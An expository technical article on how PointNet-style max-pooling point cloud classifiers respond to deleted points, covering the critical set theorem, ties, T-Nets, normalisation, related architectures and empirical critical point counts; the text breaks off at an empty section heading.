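# Critical point sets and robustness to deleted points in max-pooling point cloud classifiers

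## Point clouds, max pooling and the deletion of points

A point cloud is a set of points in three-dimensional space that trace the surface of an object or a scene. Each point has three coordinates, and some formats add a colour or a surface direction. Laser scanners, the lidar units on cars and depth cameras produce point clouds, and software can also compute them from ordinary photographs or sample them from a computer model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023) lists healthcare, self-driving cars, drones and robotics among the fields that feed point clouds to neural networks. A common task is classification, in which the network receives the cloud of a single object and has to name its class, such as chair, lamp or airplane.

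Real point clouds are seldom complete. One object may hide part of another, optical scanners have trouble with dark, shiny or transparent surfaces, and someone may remove points on purpose to mislead the classifier. How much a missing point matters depends on how the network combines its points. One influential family of classifiers, which began with PointNet in 2016, computes a list of numbers for each point and then keeps only the largest value in each position across all the points. In the basic version, deleting every point that holds none of these largest values leaves the answer unchanged. This makes the classifier somewhat robust to missing data, but it is harder to establish whether it guarantees robustness against an adversary who chooses which points to delete.

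### The basic PointNet

A computer stores a cloud of n points as a table with n rows, but the order of the rows carries no information about the object. The same 1,024 points can be listed in 1,024! different orders, a number with more than 2,600 digits, and a classifier should give the same answer for all of them.

*PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) compared three ways to make a network's output independent of the order of its input points. Sorting the points first works badly because no ordering of points in space stays stable when the points move slightly. An ordinary network reached only 45.0% accuracy on sorted points, compared with 24.2% on unsorted ones. A recurrent network, which reads the points one after another and has to learn that their order is irrelevant, reached 78.5%. The best results came from symmetric functions, whose values do not depend on the order of their inputs.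 Averaging the features of all points gave 83.8%, an attention-weighted sum gave 83.0%, and taking the maximum gave 87.1%.

The network with the maximum works in three steps.

1. A small network h, the point function, turns the coordinates of one point into K numbers, its features. The same h, with the same weights, processes every point separately. In the original model it has layers of 64, 64, 64, 128 and 1,024 units, so K = 1,024.
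2. Max pooling goes through the features one at a time and keeps the largest value that any point reaches. For feature j of a cloud S, this is u_j(S) = max over x in S of h_j(x). The K maxima form the pooled feature u(S), and K is the bottleneck dimension.
3. The head γ, with layers of 512 and 256 units, turns the pooled feature into one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction.

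In one line, f(S) = γ(u(S)), where f(S) stands for the class scores.

In a toy cloud of three points with two features each, point A has the features (0.9, 0.1), B has (0.4, 0.7) and C has (0.5, 0.6). Max pooling gives (0.9, 0.7), taking the first value from A and the second from B. Deleting C leaves the pooled feature unchanged, and since the head receives nothing else, the scores stay exactly the same. Deleting B instead lowers the second value to 0.6, which comes from C. The head then receives a different input, so the prediction may change. A and B form the critical set of this cloud. Qi and colleagues proved that every cloud has a critical set of at most K points.

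The argument holds only if h processes each point separately, because otherwise deleting one point could change the features of the others. The full PointNet does not quite meet this condition, because it contains two extra alignment networks, called T-Nets. The first comes before h and predicts a 3 × 3 matrix from the raw cloud. The model multiplies the coordinates of every point by this matrix, with the aim of aligning objects in different poses. The second T-Net, partway through h, predicts a 64 × 64 matrix, which the model applies in the same way to the 64 features that each point has at that stage. Both T-Nets are themselves small PointNets, with shared layers of 64, 128 and 1,024 units and their own max pooling.

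Adding both T-Nets raised accuracy from 87.1% to 89.2%, but they complicate the study of deletion. Deleting a point that held a maximum inside a T-Net can change the predicted matrix, which then changes the features of every remaining point. The formula f(S) = γ(u(S)) with a fixed h therefore describes the network without T-Nets exactly, but it describes the full network only as long as the matrices stay the same.

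Newer classifiers depart further from it. *Enhancing 3D Point Cloud Classification with ModelNet-R and Point-SkipNet* (Saeid, Salarpour and MohajerAnsari, 2025) introduced Point-SkipNet, which still ends in max pooling over points. Before pooling, the network selects a subset of points that covers the shape and groups each of them with its neighbours, so deleting one point can alter several features and even change which points are selected.

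### The ModelNet40 benchmark

The accuracies above come from ModelNet40, which is also the usual benchmark for point deletion. It is a subset of the collection in *3D ShapeNets* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2014), which has 151,128 computer-aided design (CAD) models in 660 categories, downloaded from online libraries. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk checked whether each model matched its category, and the researchers then checked the models by hand. ModelNet40 has 12,311 models in 40 classes, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. Class sizes range from 84 to 989 models.

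A CAD model is a mesh of flat faces, so each experimenter first has to convert it into points. Qi and colleagues sampled 1,024 points uniformly over the surface and scaled the result to fit a unit sphere. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) used 2,048 points, and *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) used 10,000. These differences matter when comparing results, because fifty deleted points are about 5% of a cloud of 1,024, about 2.4% of one of 2,048, and 0.5% of one of 10,000.

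The benchmark is old but still in use. Saeid and colleagues found that it contains wrong labels, nearly flat objects and overlapping classes. They revised five classes, moving 171 of the 339 "plant" models to "flower pot" and 72 of the 169 "flower pot" models to "vase". PointNet scored 89.2% on the original data and 91.4% after training and testing on the revised version, so some of its apparent errors are probably labelling errors. PointNet is no longer a strong classifier by current standards; in the same comparison, a later network, PointMLP, reached 94.1% on the original data. PointNet is still useful for studying deletion because one can write down exactly what it does with each point.

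ModelNet40 clouds are also much cleaner than sensor data. Alonso, Li and Li (2025), in *ModelNet40-E*, trained PointNet on the clean clouds and then tested it on clouds with simulated lidar noise. Accuracy fell from 88.9% to 65.1% at the lightest of three noise levels. The noise shifts points and replaces a few with random ones rather than deleting them, but the drop is still a reason not to use any ModelNet40 result to predict accuracy on data from a car's scanner.

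### Three questions about deletion

A classifier's robustness to missing points can mean at least three things, which people often conflate. S∖D denotes the point cloud S without the deleted set of points D.

In the easiest version of the problem, the set D of deleted points is fixed, and one run of the network is enough to check whether it predicts the same class for S∖D as for S. Sensors tend to lose points in a pattern of this kind, with a whole side of the object missing. For example, *UPP* (2025), a study of noisy and incomplete clouds, creates its incomplete ModelNet40 clouds by choosing a viewpoint at random and removing the 25% of points farthest from it.

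In random deletion, D is drawn uniformly from all sets of t points. The quantity of interest is the probability that the prediction stays the same, which can be estimated by repeating the draw. Most published tests report a coarser measure, the accuracy over the whole test set after random deletion. This accuracy can stay level while individual predictions change, if about as many clouds go from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

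In worst-case deletion, an adversary chooses the set D of points to delete. A prediction is robust under a deletion budget t only if it stays the same for *every* D of at most t points. Checking every set is infeasible even for a small budget such as t = 10, because a cloud of 1,024 points has about 3 × 10²³ subsets of exactly ten points.

Good results under random deletion are weak evidence of robustness in the worst case. Suppose that the prediction for a cloud of 1,024 points changes if ten particular points are all deleted, but not if any of them remains. Deleting half of the cloud at random removes all ten in fewer than one trial in a thousand. An experimenter who ran a hundred trials would probably see no failure and might report that the classifier tolerates the loss of 512 points, even though an adversary could change the prediction by deleting those ten.

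### Attacks, certificates and certified accuracy

An attack is a procedure that searches for a harmful D within the budget. Naderi and Bajić call an attack that only removes points a "point drop attack". They distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the architecture and weights, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Most point drop attacks begin by estimating which points matter most to the classifier. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust for that cloud and budget, since anyone can delete the same points and check that the prediction changes.

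A failed attack shows much less than a successful one, because it tried only some of the possible sets of points, chosen by a rule of thumb, and a better search might succeed. The history of point cloud defences gives good reason to take this possibility seriously. Zhang and colleagues point to later attacks, designed against a particular defence, that succeeded 100% of the time against classifiers trained to withstand attack.

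A deletion certificate closes the gap from the other side. It is a proof, for one input, that no deletion of up to t points changes the predicted class. It covers every attacker, whatever they know and however long they search. It does not establish that the prediction is right, because a classifier can be certifiably stable in its mistakes. The usual measure, certified accuracy, therefore asks for both. For m test clouds, let t*ᵢ be the largest budget for which cloud i has a certificate. Then, following the definition of Liu and colleagues,

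certified accuracy at t = (number of clouds i with a correct prediction and t*ᵢ ≥ t) / m.

Some certificates are deterministic and therefore always correct. Others rely on random sampling and have an error probability. Zhang and colleagues note that at an error probability of 0.001, one guarantee in a thousand is wrong on average, so wrong guarantees accumulate in a system that classifies clouds continuously.

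For a single classifier, these quantities bracket the one that matters:

certified accuracy at t ≤ true worst-case accuracy at t ≤ accuracy under any one attack with budget t.

The first inequality holds because a proof method may fail to certify a cloud that is safe. The second holds because an attack may miss a harmful set. A wide gap between the two bounds can therefore mean that the attack is weak, that the proof method is loose, or both.

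The literature on deletion has a gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, and the meaning of that gap is open to dispute. Liu and colleagues found that an undefended network under a deletion attack could keep a higher accuracy than their defended classifier could certify. They concluded that existing deletion attacks are "not strong enough". Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion two years later, because every method they tested was much more robust to deletion than to attacks that add or modify the same number of points.

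Weak attacks may well be part of the explanation. But the first comparison is between an upper bound for one classifier and a lower bound for another, which could be far apart even if the attack were perfect. The second has another plausible explanation, at least for max-pooling networks, which is that deleting points is a weaker attack than adding them. An added point can raise any number of the 1,024 pooled values at once, whereas a deletion can only lower them, and each falls no further than the largest value among the remaining points. Measuring how much weaker deletion is would require certificates for the network itself.

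### Which evidence answers which question

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof about the architecture | Deleting particular points, those outside the critical set, changes nothing, for any cloud and any weights | What happens when critical points go |
| Random trials | How often predictions survive random deletion | Harmful sets too rare for chance to find |
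| Attacks | That a harmful set exists within the budget; an upper limit on worst-case accuracy | Whether clouds that survived the attack are safe |
| Controlled comparisons | Whether the pooling or the training causes a difference in robustness | Anything that the deletion test behind the comparison would miss |
| Proofs for single inputs | That one prediction survives every deletion of up to t points; a lower limit on worst-case accuracy | Whether clouds without a certificate are unsafe |

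A controlled comparison changes one part of the network, for example by replacing max pooling with average pooling, and repeats a deletion test with the rest of the network and its training unchanged. If the test deletes points at random, the result applies only to random deletion.

For a proof about a single input, one also has to check whether it covers the trained max-pooling network itself or a new classifier that runs the network on many small parts of the cloud and takes a vote. Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both certify voting classifiers of this kind. Their guarantees don't cover the original network run once on the whole cloud, so its prediction may still change when a few points are deleted.

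## What is proved about max pooling and deleted points

The basic PointNet's tolerance of missing points follows from a short theorem, which Qi and colleagues proved in the paper that introduced the network. It applies to any classifier of the form f(S) = γ(u(S)) with a fixed point function h. For every cloud S there are two sets, C_S and N_S, such that

(a) f(T) = f(S) for every cloud T with C_S ⊆ T ⊆ N_S, and

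(b) |C_S| ≤ K.

Here ⊆ means "is contained in", and |C_S| is the number of points in C_S. The critical set C_S is a subset of the cloud that alone determines the scores. The upper-bound set N_S contains every position where an extra point would not change the pooled feature. The cloud T can be S with points removed, added, or both.

### The proof

1. Choose the critical set. The cloud is finite, so for each feature j at least one point x_j in S attains the maximum, which means that h_j(x_j) = u_j(S). Pick one such point for each feature and collect the picks in C_S. The same point may be picked for several features, so C_S has at most K points. This proves (b).
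2. Build the upper-bound set. Let N_S contain every position x in the input space for which h_j(x) ≤ u_j(S) holds for all K features. No point of S exceeds the maximum over S, so S itself lies inside N_S.
3. Compare T with S. For any feature j, the cloud T contains x_j, so u_j(T) is at least u_j(S). Every point of T also lies in N_S, so u_j(T) is at most u_j(S). The two values are therefore equal.
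4. Apply the head. Since u(T) = u(S), the head receives the same K numbers for both clouds and produces the same scores.

The theorem is simpler for deletions. Deleting a set D from S leaves S∖D, which lies inside S and therefore inside N_S, so the only remaining condition is that D contains no point of C_S. Any or all of the other points in S can be deleted without changing the output, even if an adversary chooses them.

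The argument doesn't depend on the weights or require h or γ to be continuous. It holds for an untrained network with random weights, and for clouds that the network classifies wrongly. The printed version is less precise than the steps above, but its two slips don't affect the result. It defines clouds as sets of exactly n points, although T usually has a different number, and its last sentence mixes up the names of two sets.

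N_S, the largest point cloud that gives the same pooled feature as S, usually contains infinitely many positions. Qi and colleagues approximated it by filling a cube of edge length 2, which encloses the unit sphere, with points and running them through the network. They kept the points whose features did not exceed the pooled feature in any coordinate. In their pictures, the critical set roughly follows the object's skeleton.

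### A cloud of five points

A small example makes the theorem concrete. Suppose that a cloud has five points and that h computes three features for each of them.

| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| b | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| d | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| e | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Largest value | 0.9 (a) | 0.6 (c) | 0.7 (b) |
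| Runner-up value | 0.8 (b) | 0.5 (d) | 0.6 (d) |

The pooled feature is (0.9, 0.6, 0.7) and the critical set is {a, b, c}. Deleting both d and e leaves the pooled feature unchanged. Adding a point with features (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) would also leave it unchanged, because that point's position belongs to N_S. Adding a point with features (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) would raise the third pooled value from 0.7 to 0.8, so that point's position lies outside N_S.

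With average pooling, deleting a point changes the pooled feature unless that point's features equal the average. For example, the average of feature 1 is 0.46 over the five points and 0.63 after deleting d and e.

### What happens when a critical point goes

The theorem is silent about deletions that include a critical point. In the example, these deletions change the pooled feature as follows.

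| Deleted | Pooled feature afterwards | Critical set afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| d and e | (0.9, 0.6, 0.7) | a, b, c |
| a | (0.8, 0.6, 0.7) | b, c |
| b | (0.9, 0.6, 0.6) | a, c, d |
| c | (0.9, 0.5, 0.7) | a, b, d |
| a and b | (0.3, 0.6, 0.6) | c, d, e |

When a critical point is deleted, the runner-up for each maximum it held takes its place, so the critical set changes. Point d is harmless to delete while a, b and c are all present, but it holds a maximum once b or c is deleted. Even e, which is nowhere near a maximum in the full cloud, becomes critical after a and b are deleted. Whether a point is critical therefore depends on which other points are in the cloud, and an adversary who can delete several points can make a non-critical point critical. Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, pointed to the same replacement effect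 to explain why PointNet's accuracy did not collapse at once when they deleted critical points.

Whether a change in the pooled feature changes the prediction depends on the head. Suppose there are two classes, where the first class's score is the first pooled value and the second's is a constant. Deleting point a lowers the first score from 0.9 to 0.8, which changes the prediction if the constant is 0.85 but not if it is 0.5. The point features and the critical set are identical in both cases, so the critical set alone cannot determine whether the prediction changes. Continuity of h helps a little, since a remaining point very close to the deleted one has similar features, but continuity alone does not bound how far the scores can move.

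The pooled feature can also change while the scores stay exactly the same. Wicker and Kwiatkowska overlooked this in a theorem. They claimed that an attacker who cannot see inside the network can find the critical set by deleting each point in turn and checking whether the output changes, provided that all weights in the head are non-zero. But most heads contain ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Consider a head whose only hidden unit computes max(0, u₁ + u₂ + u₃ − 3). All three weights are non-zero, yet the unit outputs zero both for the full five-point cloud, where u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is 2.2, and after a is deleted, where the sum is 2.1. The attacker would wrongly conclude that a is not critical. The theorem is therefore false as stated, though this failure is probably rarer in practice because trained heads have hundreds of hidden units.

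The pooled feature can change without changing the prediction. *Learning to Sample* (2018), a study of how to choose a small number of useful points from a cloud, tested PointNet after deleting the entire critical set from every test cloud. Accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 87.7%, and the paper concluded that "the critical set is not that critical". Keeping the critical set is therefore sufficient for the same answer but not necessary. The result is weaker evidence about robustness, because it covers only one particular deletion per cloud. An adversary who chose points for their effect on the scores could do more damage while deleting fewer of them.

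The theorem doesn't rank the critical points either. *PointCloud Saliency Maps* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) criticised it for this and for not carrying over to more complicated networks. Both that paper and *Learning to Sample* tried ranking points by how many of the K features each one holds. But this count doesn't reflect how the head uses those features or how close the runner-up values are. A point that holds one feature may matter more than a point that holds fifty, if the one feature is all that separates two classes and a near neighbour has almost the same values for the fifty.

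### When the bound on the critical set is empty

Part (b) guarantees at least n − K non-critical points, so whether it shows that most points are expendable depends on the size of the cloud. The critical set is a subset of S, so it can never have more than n points anyway. The bound therefore adds information only if the cloud has more points than the network has pooled features.

The usual PointNet experiment has 1,024 points and 1,024 features, so the guaranteed minimum number of non-critical points is zero. With 2,048 points it is 1,024, and with 10,000 points it is 8,976. *Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks* (2024) states the same bound in terms of gradients. In PointNet, at least n − K points have zero gradient, so moving one of them very slightly does not change the output. In the usual experiment, this minimum is also zero.

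No sharper bound can hold for all networks. This is proved by a construction that Qi and colleagues use in another theorem, about which functions PointNet can approximate. For points on a line segment, they divide the segment into K equal intervals and give each interval its own feature, which equals 1 for a point inside the interval and decreases with distance outside it. If n points lie inside n different intervals, each is the only point that reaches 1 in its interval's feature, so every point is critical and deleting any one changes the pooled feature. In trained networks, a smaller share of the points is critical. Wicker and Kwiatkowska counted around 450 to 500 critical points in clouds of 2,048, but they measured particular clouds, and the bound would allow twice as many.

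A smaller K would make the bound more informative. With K = 64 and 1,024 points, at least 960 points are non-critical in every cloud. But it would also reduce accuracy, since Qi and colleagues gained 2 to 4 percentage points by widening the bottleneck from 64 to 1,024 features. According to *On permutation-invariant neural networks* (2024), a survey of networks for sets, a max-pooling network also needs about as many pooled features as there are points to represent every continuous function of the cloud. By the theorem, if K is smaller than n, every cloud has a non-critical point, and moving that point on top of a critical one leaves the output unchanged. A function such as the sum of all coordinates does change, so the network cannot represent it. A design with a useful bound on |C_S| therefore cannot represent some functions, although it may well not need them to classify chairs and tables.

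### Ties and two definitions of the critical set

Qi and colleagues pick one maximising point for each feature. Wicker and Kwiatkowska call a point critical if deleting it, and nothing else, changes the pooled feature. In symbols, their set is

W_S = {x in S : u(S∖{x}) ≠ u(S)}.

A point belongs to W_S exactly when it is the only point attaining the maximum of some feature. If no feature has a tie for its maximum, the two definitions give the same set. In the five-point cloud, both give {a, b, c}.

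The two sets can differ when there are ties. Suppose we add a sixth point a′ to the cloud, an exact duplicate of a. The pooled feature is still (0.9, 0.6, 0.7). Deleting either copy alone changes nothing, because the other still supplies the 0.9, so neither belongs to W_S, which shrinks to {b, c}. But the pooled feature of {b, c} is (0.8, 0.6, 0.7), so W_S is not enough to determine the scores. Under the definition of Qi and colleagues, the critical set is either {a, b, c} or {a′, b, c}, depending on which copy we pick, and either set is enough to determine the scores.

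A condition that covers every case uses all the maximising points. Let M_j be the set of points in S that attain the maximum of feature j. A pooled value survives as long as one of its maximising points survives. For any deleted set D that leaves at least one point, therefore,

u(S∖D) = u(S) exactly when D contains none of the sets M_1, …, M_K in full.

In the six-point cloud, M_1 = {a, a′}, M_2 = {c} and M_3 = {b}, so an adversary must delete both a and a′ to lower the first pooled value. W_S contains the points common to every valid choice of C_S, while the union of all the M_j contains every point that appears in at least one valid choice. This union always determines the pooled feature, but it may have more than K points. For example, with one feature and two duplicate points, it has two points although K = 1. The printed proof of Qi and colleagues takes "the union of all x_j", which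 establishes part (b) only if it is read as taking one point per feature.

Wicker and Kwiatkowska also give a shortcut for PointNet, which counts a point as critical if its value is greater than or equal to the values of all other points. Because of the "or equal", the shortcut counts both copies of the point a as critical, while their definition excludes both. Two implementations of the paper could therefore produce different critical sets.

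The difference matters once the adversary may delete more than one point. W_S is enough for single deletions, but deleting the set {a, a′}, which contains no point of W_S, still changes the pooled feature. If every point of a cloud appears twice, W_S is empty. An attack that deletes only points from W_S, like Wicker and Kwiatkowska's, then has nothing to delete, even though removing the right pairs might flip the prediction. A guarantee against t deletions requires either C_S or the sets M_j.

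Duplicate points cause ties. Uniform sampling from a surface almost never produces them, but padding does. To turn images of handwritten digits into clouds of exactly 256 points, Qi and colleagues padded each smaller cloud with copies of one of its points, noting that the choice of point doesn't affect the maximum. ReLU units can also cause ties. If a feature is zero for every point of the cloud, all n points tie, and a program that looks up the maximising point will return one of them, often the first in the list. That point enters C_S without contributing anything. One can leave such features out when computing C_S, since they stay at zero as long as any point remains.

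Max pooling ignores duplicate points. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) proves that a suitable max-pooling function can distinguish any two collections of points that differ in which points occur, but no max-pooling function can distinguish collections that differ only in how often each point occurs. Repeating every point t + 1 times before classification is therefore an easy way to make a classifier look robust, because deleting any t entries leaves at least one copy of every point. This doesn't help against an adversary who removes points before they are copied.

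The same property limits what the network can compute. On a line, the three-point clouds {0, 0, 1} and {0, 1, 1} have averages 1/3 and 2/3. Max pooling treats both as the set {0, 1}, so the network gives them the same output, and its estimate of the average must be off by at least 1/6 for at least one of them. Moving the duplicates slightly apart does not help, because a continuous network gives nearly equal outputs for nearly equal clouds. The survey on permutation-invariant networks credits Bueno and Hylton with the general result that PointNet cannot approximate averages such as the centre of mass to arbitrary accuracy for clouds of three or more points.

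### T-Nets and the rest of the PointNet pipeline

The T-Nets of the full PointNet violate the theorem's assumption of a fixed h, but the output still stays exactly the same if the deletion keeps the critical points of all three pooling stages. Let C₁, C₂ and C₃ be the sets of critical points for the first T-Net, the second T-Net and the final pooling, all computed on the full cloud S, and let T be the set of points that remain after the deletion.

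1. If T contains C₁, the first T-Net pools the same values as before and predicts the same 3 × 3 matrix. Every remaining point gets the same aligned coordinates, and so the same 64 features at the entrance to the second T-Net.
2. If T also contains C₂, the second T-Net predicts the same 64 × 64 matrix. Every remaining point then has the same 1,024 features at the final pooling.
3. If T also contains C₃, the final pooled feature is the same, and so are the scores.

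Each of the three stages pools 1,024 features, so the set to keep, C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ C₃, may have up to 3,072 points. This bound therefore doesn't guarantee that any points can be deleted from clouds of 1,024 or 2,048 points. For a cloud of 10,000, it guarantees that at least 6,928 points can be deleted together.

Later work often overlooks the T-Nets. *Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks* and *InfoCons* (2025), a study of which parts of a cloud a classifier relies on, both take the critical points to be those that remain active after the last max-pooling layer. This is the right set for the basic PointNet, but in the full network it is only C₃, and a point outside it can still influence the output through a T-Net matrix. The claim that every point outside the critical set has zero gradient has the same limitation. *InfoCons* also describes Critical Points++, a later variant that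 uses mean pooling to give each point a continuous score. A low score may be a good hint that a point is unimportant, but the theorem covers only points that hold no maximum at all.

Nearly all of PointNet's layers use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature using a mean and a spread. During training, the layer computes these from the current batch, so every point affects the features of every other point. At test time it normally uses stored values, so h is again a fixed function of a single point. The invariance therefore holds in test mode but fails for any method that recomputes the statistics on the incoming data.

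A further condition concerns what happens before the network receives the cloud. In *PointNet++*, the 2017 sequel to PointNet, Qi and colleagues shifted each cloud to have its mean at the origin and scaled it to fit inside a unit ball. They remarked that earlier networks for point sets are sensitive to such choices. If an object loses points before this step, the mean moves. For a cloud with mean m, deleting t of its n points, which have the mean m_D, gives the new mean

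m′ = m + (t / (n − t)) · (m − m_D).

For a cloud already centred in the unit ball, the shift is therefore at most t / (n − t). Deleting 10 of 1,024 points can move the mean by about 1% of the radius, and deleting 50 can move it by about 5%. These shifts are small, but re-centring applies them to every remaining point. This may change all the features, including those of the critical points, so the theorem no longer applies.

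Rescaling can do more damage with fewer deletions, because the scale depends only on the point farthest from the centre. If that point lies at distance 1 and the next farthest at 0.8, deleting it makes the rescaled cloud 25% larger. The scaling step is in effect another maximum over points, with its own critical point. If the centre is fixed, adding the farthest point to the set to keep restores the exact invariance. This repair doesn't work for centring at the mean, because every point contributes to the mean. One could instead centre the cloud on the middle of its bounding box, which depends on at most six extreme points.

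The theorem applies when points are deleted after normalisation and the rest are not normalised again, for example if an experimenter removes rows from an already normalised table. It does not apply when a lidar misses a chair leg, because the software then normalises whatever points arrive.

Some programs require a fixed number of points, so they fill the gaps that deletion leaves. With the basic PointNet, overwriting a deleted point with a copy of a remaining one is equivalent to deleting it. Overwriting it with zeros adds a point at the origin, so the pooled feature is the same as after a true deletion only if the origin belongs to the upper-bound set of the remaining cloud. Zheng and colleagues tested a similar substitution on thousands of pairs of clouds, deleting 100 of 1,024 points in one cloud of each pair and moving the same 100 points to the centre in the other. PointNet assigned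 both clouds the same class in more than 95% of pairs. This supports their use of the substitution to estimate the importance of points, but a proof cannot rely on it because it occasionally gives a different result from deletion.

If the program samples 1,024 points at random from a cloud of 10,000, the prediction may vary from run to run even when no points are deleted. Farthest-point sampling is more predictable. It starts from one point and repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already chosen. Deleting points that it would not have chosen leaves the sample unchanged, provided that the starting point and the rule for breaking ties stay the same. If a chosen point is deleted, even one that is not critical for PointNet, the procedure picks another in its place, which can alter all the later picks. The new sample may contain points outside N_S, so pooled values can rise as well as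 fall.

### PointNet++ and DGCNN

PointNet++ builds farthest-point sampling into the network. The single-scale classification version selects 512 centroids from the cloud. Around each centroid it gathers the points within a radius of 0.2, up to a maximum number, and expresses their coordinates relative to the centroid. A small PointNet then max-pools each neighbourhood into one feature vector. A second stage does the same with 128 centroids and a radius of 0.4, and a final PointNet pools the result into 1,024 features.

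The theorem does not automatically carry over, even though every pooling step is a maximum. Deleting a centroid makes the network select a different one, which can change later selections and the relative coordinates in many neighbourhoods. Also, when a neighbourhood at its size limit loses a point, a point that was previously left out can take its place and may have larger features than any of the old members.

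The invariance still holds if the starting point of the sampling is fixed, all centroids remain, no neighbourhood has reached its point limit, and the deleted points supply no maximum in any neighbourhood. But the 512 centroids alone are half of a 1,024-point cloud, and the neighbourhoods may add many more points that must be kept.

Without a fixed starting point, the pooled feature can vary even for an intact cloud. Qi and colleagues ran their trained PointNet++ ten times on each test cloud with different random seeds and found that the feature vector varied by about 2.1% of its norm. Accuracy varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.17 percentage points. This empirical stability differs from the exact equality that Theorem 2 guarantees for the basic PointNet.

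DGCNN, introduced in *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018), departs further from the theorem's assumptions. Each of its four main layers connects every point to its 20 nearest neighbours, computes a feature vector for each connection, and takes the maximum over each point's connections. The first layer finds neighbours by position and later layers find them by their features, so the network rebuilds its graph of neighbours at each layer. PointNet is the special case in which each point's only neighbour is itself.

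DGCNN fixes the number of neighbours, so a point that loses one neighbour gains another. Suppose each point has two neighbours, and those of some point p supply the values 0.3 and 0.5, so the maximum at p is 0.5. If the neighbour with 0.3, which held no maximum, is deleted, the third-nearest point replaces it. If that point supplies 0.9, the value at p rises to 0.9. DGCNN therefore lacks two properties of the basic PointNet, in which deleting a point can never raise a feature and deleting a point that holds no maximum can never change one. The new value at p can also change which points count as neighbours in the next layer, so the effect of one deletion may spread through the cloud.

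Wang and colleagues describe the final pooling in DGCNN as a maximum or a sum over points, and *Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks* notes that DGCNN uses mean pooling alongside max pooling. If the final step uses a sum or a mean, practically every point contributes to the result, so there is generally no set of non-critical points.

The theorem doesn't cover networks that convert the cloud to a grid of small cubes either. Wicker and Kwiatkowska tried to extend critical sets to VoxNet, a network of this type, but found that every input point had some influence, so they called the most influential 25% critical. This gives an attacker a useful list of targets but doesn't guarantee that deleting the other 75% is harmless.

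Exact invariance to some deletions does not make a network robust to all of them. When Zheng and colleagues deleted the points that their method rated most important, PointNet lost the most accuracy of the three networks they tested and DGCNN the least. They suspected that DGCNN's use of local and global structure compensates for missing points. The theorem is compatible with this ranking because it covers only the deletion of points that hold no maximum, and an adversary has no reason to delete those.

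## Critical sets in trained networks and tests with random deletion

In the usual PointNet experiment, with 1,024 points and 1,024 features, the theorem does not guarantee that even one point is expendable. To find out how many points are expendable in practice, researchers have counted the critical points in trained networks and measured how far accuracy falls when points are deleted at random. PointNet does well in these tests, but mostly for reasons the theorem doesn't cover.

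### How many points are critical

Wicker and Kwiatkowska trained PointNets on ModelNet40 and on ModelNet10, a smaller benchmark with ten classes, and counted the critical points in 1,000 test objects. They found 450 to 500 per cloud of 2,048 points, a little under a quarter. *Learning to Sample* reports an average of 429 for clouds of 1,024 points, or 42%. The larger clouds have twice as many points but only about a tenth more critical ones. This comparison is rough because the networks come from different training runs, but it suggests that the count depends more on the features than on the size of the cloud.

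Both counts are well below 1,024, the number of features, because one point can hold the maximum of many features. The average critical point holds 2.2 features in the larger clouds and 2.4 in the smaller ones. Some sharing would occur by pure chance. If one assigned each of 1,024 features to a random point in a cloud of 2,048, the expected number of different points with at least one feature would be

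2,048 × (1 − (1 − 1/2,048)^1,024) ≈ 806.

For a cloud of 1,024 points, the same calculation gives about 647 critical points. The trained networks have 34% to 41% fewer, so some points must supply the maximum for far more than an equal share of the features. Part of the difference may come from features that are zero at every point, because a program credits each of these ties to a single point.

Geometry is another reason why many features can reach their maximum at the same point. If a feature simply increases in one direction in space, its maximum lies at a corner of the cloud's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. The tip of an airplane's wing is the farthest point in a whole range of similar directions, so every such feature in that range has its maximum there, while a point in the middle of a flat panel holds none. Trained features are more complicated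 and can peak anywhere, but the example shows why a projecting point may hold dozens of maxima.

### Where the critical points lie

Qi and colleagues describe the critical set as a skeleton, meaning a sparse set of key points that still outlines the object. These points all lie on the object's surface, not along its centre line. They also computed critical sets for a teapot, a rabbit, a hand and a human body from outside their training collections, and concluded that the learned features carry over to new kinds of shape.

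To find out what single features respond to, Qi and colleagues picked 15 at random, evaluated them throughout a cube around the object, and marked the positions where the value exceeded 0.5. The features responded to different regions of various shapes, scattered through the whole space. Each feature works roughly like a detector for surface in its own region. They also compared pairs of similar chairs and tables, and proposed finding corresponding parts by matching the points that gave the maximum value of the same feature in both objects.

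*Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks* found that critical points mark prominent regions but that their selection elsewhere looks nearly random. The paper also shows that the boundary between critical and non-critical points becomes more abrupt as the sampling becomes finer. Influence on the output drops to zero between a critical point and a non-critical neighbor, and the distance between them shrinks as the cloud gets denser.

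Both observations make sense if neighbouring points have almost equal feature values, as two neighbours on a smooth panel do. The point with the slightly larger value determines the maximum. If that point is deleted, its neighbour determines the maximum instead, and the value barely changes. A non-critical point may therefore be an almost perfect substitute for a critical one.

The training method also affects which points become critical. *Self-Supervised Learning with Multi-View Rendering for 3D Point Cloud Analysis* (2022) compared three kinds of pre-training: its own method, which uses rendered images of the object; Jigsaw, which trains the network to put shuffled pieces of a cloud back in place; and OcCo, which trains it to fill in hidden parts. In selected examples, Jigsaw sometimes led to sparse critical points, and OcCo tended to leave out points along thin parts. The paper's own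 method gave more faithful outlines and thicker upper-bound shapes, and the paper suggested that this might make its network more robust to changes in the points. But the upper-bound shape concerns added and moved points, so a thicker one is not evidence of robustness to deletion.

### The critical point layer

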